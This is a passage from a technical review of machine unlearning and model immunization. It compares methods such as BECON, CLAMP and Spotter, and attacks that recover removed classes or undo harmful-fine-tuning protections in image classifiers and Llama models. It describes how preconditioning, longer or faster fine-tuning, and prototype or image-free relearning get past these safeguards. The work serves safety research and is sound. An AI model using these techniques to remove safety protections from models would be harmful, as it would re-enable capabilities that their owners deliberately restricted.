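The values of κ for deep networks are also rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed them on random groups of 100 images and averaged over 20 groups. ResNet-18 has 512 features and the ViT has 768, but 100 images can vary in at most 100 independent directions. A probe trained on thousands of images learns in many more directions, and the flattest of these could make its κ quite different.

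Linear probes on Stanford Cars give more direct evidence. On both networks, a probe learned more slowly with the immunized backbone than with any other backbone compared.

### What a large condition number leaves open

An invertible linear map destroys no information. In the two-feature example, after the second feature is doubled, output weights of 3 and 2 give the same score as 3 and 4 did before, because 3x₁ + 2(2x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Zheng and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the best possible loss on U stays exactly the same for a linear backbone. The same guarantee holds for R, so an adversary who trains for long enough gets as good a classifier as before, and immunization can affect only how long that takes.

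Even the delay depends on the adversary using plain gradient descent. With a squared loss, the best output weights solve a set of linear equations. A computer can solve these directly in very little time for a few hundred features, unless κ is so large that rounding errors spoil the answer. An adversary who prefers gradient descent can first rescale the features so that they vary equally in every direction, a form of preconditioning, which Zheng and colleagues themselves describe as a widely used way to lower κ. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent also helps, because its number of steps grows with the square root of κ. At κ = 1,000, its standard bound falls 100-fold in about 140 steps, compared with about 4,600 for plain gradient descent.

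Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) generalize this objection in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They found that an adversary can undo a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They consider cryptographic methods and changes to a network's architecture more promising.

The theory also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which changes the backbone and therefore the shape of the loss. In the ViT, every block before the last is unchanged, so an adversary could discard the last block and train an output layer on the features beneath it, which would probably work nearly as well.

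The bound also cannot prove that training is slow, because it gives only an upper limit on the error that remains after t steps. In the valley with curvatures of 100 and 1, for example, κ is 100, but a single step reaches the bottom if the starting weights are wrong only across the valley. A flat direction delays the adversary only if the right answers depend on it, and κ does not measure whether they do.

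### Adding a plateau

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) made the same objection to the bound and derived a lower bound on the remaining loss to go with the upper one. They start from the fact that one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at most about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of length 10 can lower the loss by 1, but a gradient of length 0.1 by only 0.0001.

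For most useful learning rates, their result has the form

remaining gap ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t+1)) × starting gap − G

The gap is the difference between the current loss on R and the lowest possible loss. G is a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths over the training steps. A large κ keeps the first term from shrinking quickly, and small gradients keep G low. To be sure that training is slow, the owner needs a large κ and a plateau, a region around the published weights where the loss on R is almost flat.

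Small gradients are not enough by themselves, because they can also mean that the model has nearly learned R. Under the same assumptions, the remaining gap is at most the squared length of the gradient divided by twice the smallest curvature, so a plateau far from the solution is possible only if some direction is very flat. For a gradient of length 0.1, a smallest curvature of 1 limits the gap to 0.005, which leaves little to learn, while a smallest curvature of 0.0001 allows a gap of up to 50.

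This argument is better than the 2025 one, but it still assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent on all the data at once. It also needs the gradients to stay small throughout the adversary's training, but an owner can flatten the loss only near the published weights.

The method that Nguyen and colleagues built on this theory, BECON, adds two parts to ordinary safety training:

- The plateau term takes one small simulated step that lowers the loss on R and penalises the model according to how far the loss falls. It amounts to a one-step version of the simulated training in Learning to Obstruct.
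- The curvature terms split a batch of R into small groups and compute a gradient for each. They raise the squared length of the longest gradient and lower that of the shortest. These lengths stand in for the largest and smallest curvatures, which would take far too much computation to find in a large model.

Their experiments all use language models, where R consists of harmful requests and answers. In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on grade-school maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a separate moderation model flags as harmful.

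| Safety training before release | Harmful score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.94 |
| With the curvature terms | 20.13 |
| With the plateau term | 10.40 |
| With both | 3.72 |

These figures fit the theory well, but others fit it less closely. When the harmless data consisted of film reviews, the curvature terms alone cut the harmful score from 36.29% to 12.49%, and adding the plateau term lowered it only to 11.16%. For Qwen-3-4B on the maths problems, the curvature terms did better alone (3.05%) than with the plateau term (4.77%). The effects of the two parts are also hard to separate, since both work by changing gradients. Nguyen and colleagues tracked κ itself in only one small component of a 0.6-billion-weight model, where it rose.

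They also adapted the 2025 method to Llama-2-7B. It gave a harmful score of 27.75% on the maths problems, slightly worse than ordinary safety training, and it did no better with film reviews or news articles. These results are weak evidence about image classifiers, which Zheng and colleagues designed the method for, but they suggest that it does not carry over easily to large models.

BECON's protection wears off with more training. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama model on harmful examples alone, its harmful score was 1.00% after 5 epochs, 3.43% after 10, 27.47% after 20 and 50.21% after 50. Making the learning rate five times higher also raised the score, from 1.00% to 34.33%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

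Plateaus may help less with restricted image classes. Fine-tuning a language model usually starts from the published weights, which the owner can place on a plateau, but someone who teaches an image classifier new classes normally attaches a new output layer and chooses its starting weights. A linear probe that starts from zero has a small gradient only when the features that predict the labels are small, and the adversary can enlarge those features with the same rescaling that lowers κ.

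## How much later training restores, 2025 to 2026

One test for both unlearning and immunization is to train the published model further and measure its accuracy on the restricted classes (R). For unlearning, the natural comparison is the retrained reference after the same further training, since it had not learned R beforehand. For immunization, it is the same model without the protection.

### Forgotten images that come back

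Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this test on individual images rather than whole classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 training images of airplanes. The other 4,500 stayed in the retained data, so the model was still supposed to recognise airplanes.

They picked the 500 most unusual airplanes because a model retrained without 500 typical ones still labels nearly all of them correctly. A model retrained without the unusual airplanes labelled just under half of them correctly, so the right target for an unlearning method was about 50%.

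Several methods came close to that target, including random labels, SCRUB, and circuit breakers, a technique from language models that pushes the features of the forgotten images away from their old values. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on only the kept images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained reference's accuracy stayed the same after the same extra training.

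The reference learned from the same kept images and gained nothing, so those images can't have taught the unlearned models these airplanes. The unlearned models must have retained some information about the forgotten images, which ordinary training made usable again. Fine-tuning on test images, which the models had never trained on, brought back somewhat less. The pattern was the same for 500 unusual images from all ten classes, and similar on CIFAR-100.

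A common privacy check, the membership inference attack, did not detect the problem. The attack guesses whether an image was in the training data, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 55.0% for circuit breakers, compared with 52.2% for the retrained reference. Only random labels scored far above the reference, at 94.8%. This was a simple version of the attack, and a stronger one might have done better.

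The jump from 50% to 100% does not estimate what happens after class removal, because the kept data includes 4,500 airplanes, and further training on them keeps the airplane output in use. Mai and colleagues found that when a whole class is missing, every training image pushes that class's logit down. Training on the unrestricted classes (U) alone therefore tends to lower accuracy on R. For class removal too, accuracy straight after unlearning is probably a poor guide to what the weights retain.

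### Distance from the original weights

The best predictor of resistance was how far unlearning had moved the weights, which Siddiqui and colleagues measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights. Random labels, SCRUB and circuit breakers moved the weights only a little. Methods that fine-tune on the kept images while shrinking the weights moved them further and resisted better.

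They also mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. All mixtures of the original model and the SCRUB model worked well, so the two lie in the same low-loss region. Mixtures of the original and the retrained reference failed when the proportions were roughly equal, which indicates a barrier between them. Barriers were also associated with resistance, but less reliably than distance was.

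From these observations they built three methods:

- Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the kept images.
- Distance regularisation fine-tunes on the kept images and rewards the model for moving away from its original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss at the halfway mixture, to create a barrier.

The first two resisted later training best on CIFAR-10. The third produced a high barrier but changed the weights only slightly. It resisted less well on CIFAR-10, although it did much better on CIFAR-100.

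The table compares weight distortion with fine-tuning under weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10. "Further training" means training only on the kept images.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forgotten images, after unlearning | Forgotten images, after further training | Test images, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 93.71 |
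| Weight decay | 100 | 41.75 | 66.14 | 92.80 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.50 | 61.07 | 90.14 |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.75 | 58.59 | 89.64 |

Weight distortion is an improvement, but accuracy on the forgotten images still rose by 13 to 18 points, while the reference hardly changed. Test accuracy also ended up about three points lower than with 100 epochs of weight decay. The main advantage of weight distortion is that one epoch is nearly enough. A hundred epochs of unlearning took about two and a half hours and the original training about three, so an owner with that much time might as well retrain.

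Distance regularisation was less dependable. It failed on ResNet-34, a larger network, and Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this was because they reused the settings from ResNet-18. On ImageNette, its accuracy on the forgotten images after further training was the closest to the reference (73.87% against 63.53%), but it was already 84.42% before that training, so the unlearning had hardly worked. They also tried TAR, a language-model method that simulates later training much as Learning to Obstruct does, but it added no resistance.

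The link with distance may also explain why impair and repair had such a long relearning time. Judging by the distances Tarun and colleagues measured, the method moved the weights further from the original than retraining did, which would also fit its lower accuracy on U.

### Damage near the class boundary

Work on whole classes has found a similar tension between thorough removal and damage to the rest. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, argue that the damage falls mostly on kept images that resemble the removed class, where an average over U hardly registers it. Their measure of this "over-unlearning", OU@ε, needs no images of U:

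1. Take images of R and alter each pixel by at most a small amount ε (0.03 in the main tests), in a way that makes the original model less sure of the right class. The altered images lie closer to the boundary with other classes.
2. Compute the original model's probabilities for these images, remove the restricted class, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
3. Measure how far the unlearned model's probabilities are from that target, and average over the images.

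The distance in the third step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

As a check, Ha and colleagues also measured accuracy on the 2% of test images from the kept classes (about 180 images) whose features lie nearest to the removed class's prototype. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 with one CIFAR-10 class removed. Boundary Expand moves the class into a temporary extra output and then deletes that output, and DELETE trains the model to give the rescaled probabilities. Spotter is the paper's own method. All columns except OU@ε are percentages.

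| Model | U, all test images | U, nearest 2% | OU@ε | R, recovered with five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 57.78 | not given | 100.00 |
| Retrained reference | 94.71 | 81.11 | 0.238 | 58.70 |
| Raising the loss on R | 81.37 | 37.78 | 0.327 | 2.54 |
| Random labels | 91.41 | 61.67 | 0.156 | 64.08 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 63.89 | 0.166 | 95.34 |
| Fisher noise | 87.04 | 56.11 | 0.175 | 23.92 |
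| Boundary Expand | 93.46 | 75.56 | 0.096 | 99.98 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 74.44 | 0.122 | 83.84 |
| Spotter | 94.00 | 77.22 | 0.023 | 0.24 |

The original model often gives the nearest images the restricted label, so removing that label should improve accuracy on them, and the reference is 23 points more accurate on these images than the original. SalUn's 63.89% therefore looks like an improvement on the original, but it is 17 points below the reference. Over all of U, SalUn is less than six points below the reference.

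OU@ε is harder to interpret. The retrained reference model scores 0.238, worse than seven of the nine existing methods tested, although it did best on the nearest images. This is because the second step's target is exactly what the original model would answer if the class's output row were deleted. Row deletion would therefore get a perfect score of zero, while a retrained model answers differently, leaning more towards similar classes, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and his co-authors found. Ha and colleagues claim only to measure how much of the original's behaviour survives near the boundary, not closeness to retraining. Even so, a low score should never be relied on alone. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, Boundary Expand scored 0.004, yet five images per class were then enough to recover all the forgotten training images.

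### Recovery from five images

The last column of the table comes from Ha and colleagues' "prototypical relearning attack". The attack averages the features of five images of the removed class, then replaces the class's row in the output layer with a blend of that average and the old weights, leaving the backbone unchanged. This turns the nearest-prototype test that Singh and colleagues used for measurement into a working classifier. Ha and colleagues kept only blends that lowered accuracy on U by at most one point, so that the owner would be unlikely to notice.

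SalUn's accuracy on the removed class rose from 0% before the five images to 95.34% after. Fine-tuning for one epoch on a few forgotten images had recovered little from most of the models tested, so a quick fine-tuning test would have made the removal look more durable than it was. Raising the loss on R did resist recovery, but it lowered accuracy on U by more than 12 points.

These accuracies are probably too high for new photographs, because Ha and colleagues measured them on the images that the original model had trained on. They also depend heavily on the blend. The attack recovered 58.70% from the reference using the prototype alone, but only 27.40% when the prototype made up 80% of the blend and 2.24% when it made up 60%. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) repeated the attack on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and scored it on test images. The reference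 averaged 10.51%, SalUn 44.35% and DELETE 75.94%. The reference never saw either set of images, so its fall from 59% to 11% must come from other differences, most likely the blend. The gap between a method's accuracy and the reference's is therefore more reliable than either accuracy alone.

### Scattering the features

Spotter, the defence that Ha and colleagues propose, trains the model to minimise

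λ₁L_R + (1 − λ₁)L_near + λ₂L_spread

L_R is the distance between the model's probabilities for images of R and the rescaled probabilities of the original model. L_near is the same distance for the slightly altered images, so lowering it preserves the boundary. L_spread is the average similarity between the features of pairs of images from the same removed class. Lowering it scatters these features in different directions, so their average no longer represents the class. The method uses no images of U.

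The scattering provides all the resistance. Without it (λ₂ = 0), later training on five images recovered 99.70% of a removed CIFAR-10 class, far more than the same training recovered from the reference model. With λ₂ = 0.1 it recovered 62.12%, and with λ₂ = 1 only 0.24%. Resistance was almost as strong on other datasets. After 500 people were removed from a face recognition model, training on five photographs per person recovered 7.12%, compared with 78.90% from a retrained model.

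Spotter makes a class harder to recover than if the model had never seen it. That would be odd for a deletion request, but it is what an owner worried about misuse wants. Ha and colleagues say the retrained model is not their standard. Other methods can use Spotter's terms too. Adding them to SalUn on CIFAR-10 cut recovery from 95.34% to 0.34%, and the best of 500 further attempts, with prototypes of 100 images, recovered 2.26%. Adding them to UNSC, with ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, left recovery at 18.54%.

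But an average is a crude summary of a class, so a linear probe or longer fine-tuning could pick up differences that survive the scattering. Ha and colleagues offer no guarantee against an adversary who adapts to the defence.

### Recovery without any images

Five labelled images might teach a model the class afresh instead of uncovering what it retained. Dehghani and colleagues therefore asked whether a class can return when nobody supplies any image at all. Their audit works only with the published model:

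1. Generate random lists of numbers to stand in for features, and let the output layer assign each to one of the kept classes.
2. Keep the most confident assignments as examples of those classes. Take the least confident ones, which tend to lie near boundaries between classes, and label them as the removed class.
3. Retrain the output layer on these made-up examples and test it on real photographs.

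It may seem surprising that this could work. The first step of training moves the removed class's row towards the average, s, of the made-up features that carry its label. Let z be the average of the features of real images of that class. Then the class's logit rises relative to a kept class's logit, on average over those images, if

s · z + r > 0

where r is a correction for how confident the model already is. In other words, the made-up features need not resemble the real ones, but they have to point in roughly the same direction on average. The condition covers a single step and only the part of the loss that concerns the removed class, so it explains how recovery can start, not how far it goes.

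The relearning score combines two numbers. R_f is the gain in accuracy on the removed class, and R_r is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on U, with both accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

RS = 2R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

A gain of 54 points with a loss of three gives 0.69. The score is high even for modest gains, since a gain of about 33 points with no loss gives 0.5. It is also not very sensitive to losses on U. With a gain of 60 points, losing 20 points on U lowers the score only from 0.75 to 0.69. Dehghani and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the accuracies as well. They also report ΔRS, the score minus that of a reference model retrained without the same class.

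They tested ten methods on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on ten classes each from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, removing one class at a time. The table gives ResNet-18's average percentage accuracy on the removed class after the audit. Bad Teacher trains the model to copy an untrained network on images of R. Boundary Shrink gives each forgotten image the label of a neighbouring class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
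|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 32.72 | 46.70 | 39.40 |
| Fine-tuning on U | 31.98 | 33.50 | 37.80 |
| Raising the loss on R | 56.76 | 64.90 | 33.60 |
| Raising the loss on R, training on U | 23.07 | 69.30 | 30.60 |
| Random labels | 71.57 | 81.90 | 49.60 |
| Boundary Shrink | 70.48 | 82.00 | 24.80 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 58.87 | 77.70 | 38.00 |
| SCRUB | 33.18 | 75.00 | 35.80 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.24 | 97.10 | 44.20 |
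| SalUn | 80.92 | 35.70 | 22.80 |
| DELETE | 95.19 | 61.40 | 33.80 |

Before the audit, most of these averages were close to zero, and none exceeded 13%. Bad Teacher and DELETE had almost completely hidden a CIFAR-10 class that the models' features still represented very well. On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, only random labels and Bad Teacher ended above the reference on average.

The published summary is more alarming because it reports the highest ΔRS among the classes tested. By that figure, every method exceeds the reference on every dataset. Reporting the worst class is sensible in a safety audit, but with ten classes, even a method that matches the reference on average will usually exceed it on at least one.

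The recovery also has a price. In the reference, accuracy on U fell by about three points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100.

### What recovery is evidence of

In these tests, a new output layer can recover a class only if the model's features for that class still differ from those for other classes in a way the layer can use. Recovery is direct evidence only of that difference, not that the model has memorized any training photograph. The reference model was not trained on the removed class, yet the audit used its general-purpose features to raise accuracy on that class to between 33% and 47%. A positive ΔRS is better evidence that something from the earlier training survives, but that could be general information about the class, and Dehghani and colleagues do not claim to have recovered training images.

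The reference could not, however, learn the unusual airplanes from other airplanes, so the surplus in the unlearned models was information about those 500 images. That matters a great deal for a deletion request, but someone who wants to use a restricted class can do so whether the separable features come from images of that class or of other classes.

Failing to recover removed classes is weaker evidence about what a model retains than succeeding. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes together, the audit without images recovered 0%, but prototypes from five images per class recovered 39%. Without images, the match between synthetic features and removed classes is a guess, and Dehghani and colleagues consider the audit more fragile when several classes are removed together.

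### CLAMP

Immunized classifiers should do better under further training, since they are designed to resist it. The condition-number method of Zheng, Bai and their co-authors shapes the loss so that gradient descent makes slow progress on R. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) objected that this protection is not guaranteed to last as training continues, and proposed a "trap" in the loss from which training on R would not escape. In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026) made a similar objection to methods that simulate a short period of training. Real users may run thousands of updates, enough to get past such defences.

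The CLAMP method tries to control the whole course of training on R, not only its start. It changes the published weights so that training on R becomes "locally contractive", meaning each update tends to be smaller than the one before. If each update is at most 90% as large as the last, then all the updates together, however many there are, move the weights at most ten times as far as the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). This limit on total distance also limits how much the model can improve on R, whereas a method that only slows training sets no such limit.

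The sum is bounded only locally, that is, while training stays in the region where the steps shrink. The owner does not control what happens to the weights after publication.

### Immunized classifiers on four datasets

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, from November 2026, tested both methods on Stanford Cars, Food-101 (dishes), Flowers-102 and VMMRdb-196, a second collection of car models. Chris Thomas worked on both this paper and CLAMP. The first table shows how well a linear probe learned each dataset from a ResNet-18 with and without condition-number immunization, under the kind of training the method was designed for. The accuracies are averages over five points between epochs 10 and 50. Relative loss is the share of the unprotected model's accuracy that the protection removes.

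| Dataset | Unprotected (%) | Protected (%) | Points lost | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.28 | 22.67 | 5.61 | 20.99 |
| Food-101 | 47.67 | 45.52 | 2.15 | 4.65 |
| Flowers-102 | 75.16 | 71.15 | 4.01 | 5.61 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 11.72 | 7.78 | 3.94 | 35.58 |

These effects are small, given that they were measured under the most favourable conditions. Some look larger when expressed as relative loss, which depends on the starting accuracy. Flowers-102 and VMMRdb-196 both lost about four points, but this was 6% of a high accuracy in one case and 36% of a low one in the other. An average that includes the early epochs should also overstate the effect of a method that only slows training.

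Part of the explanation may be that a large condition number does not slow training by itself, as Nguyen and colleagues argued. The choice of network matters too. Zheng, Bai and their co-authors had reported much larger effects on the condition number for a vision transformer, which the four-dataset comparison did not include.

CLAMP did better on some datasets. On Stanford Cars, it reduced accuracy by 38% in relative terms, from 15.91% for an unprotected model to roughly 10%. On Flowers-102, accuracy fell from 42.71% to 33.54%, but on Food-101 it fell only from 29.48% to 27.99%. The two methods used different training set-ups, as the different unprotected accuracies indicate, so these figures don't establish which is stronger.

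Protection weakened, in some cases to nothing, when later training differed from what the owner had anticipated. Some protection survived in two cases in the main comparison, where condition-number immunization still had a relative loss of about 27% on VMMRdb-196 and CLAMP still had a relative loss of about 17% on Stanford Cars.

### Does it raise the cost?

Defenders reasonably reply to results like these that they never hoped to make recovery impossible. As Proud and Fram (2026) explain in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, anyone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so the practical goal is to make recovery as expensive as possible without destroying related useful skills.

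This standard measures how much extra data, time or computation an adversary needs to match the performance they would get without the protection. SOPHON is the best example among image classifiers, because getting past it took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch.

The condition-number figures fall far short of that. The protection lowers the probe's accuracy from 47.67% to 45.52% on Food-101 and from 75.16% to 71.15% on Flowers-102, drops that are unlikely to deter someone who would be satisfied with the unprotected accuracy. It has more effect on the two car datasets, but even the unprotected probe is wrong at least 70% of the time on those. Someone who wanted a good car classifier would probably fine-tune the whole network instead.

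In the 2025 experiments, immunizing ResNet-18 against Stanford Cars also lowered the owner's ImageNet accuracy by nearly six points, about as much as the adversary's probe lost on cars in the November tests. A defence that reduces the owner's accuracy as much as the adversary's is hard to justify, whatever one thinks of the general argument about cost.

The case for CLAMP is stronger on Stanford Cars and Flowers-102, where the loss is large enough that an adversary would at least have to counter it. Most of the unlearning methods make recovery almost no harder, since five images or none brought back much of the class. Spotter makes recovery from a few images harder, which is useful for face recognition, where Ha and colleagues note that an adversary can easily collect a few photographs of a person from social media. How much harder it would make recovery by full fine-tuning is unknown.

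The same conflict between removing enough and damaging too much occurs in language models. Proud and Fram tried to remove programming in Perl and other harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities from public models with up to 8 billion weights, and no method they tested was both selective and durable. In the Perl experiments, edits to many layers often damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. Edits to a single layer were more selective, and in all five runs they cut the share of Perl problems solved by at least half while the pass rates for Python and Bash fell by less than ten points. But all five edited models regained at least half of the lost skill after training on eight examples.
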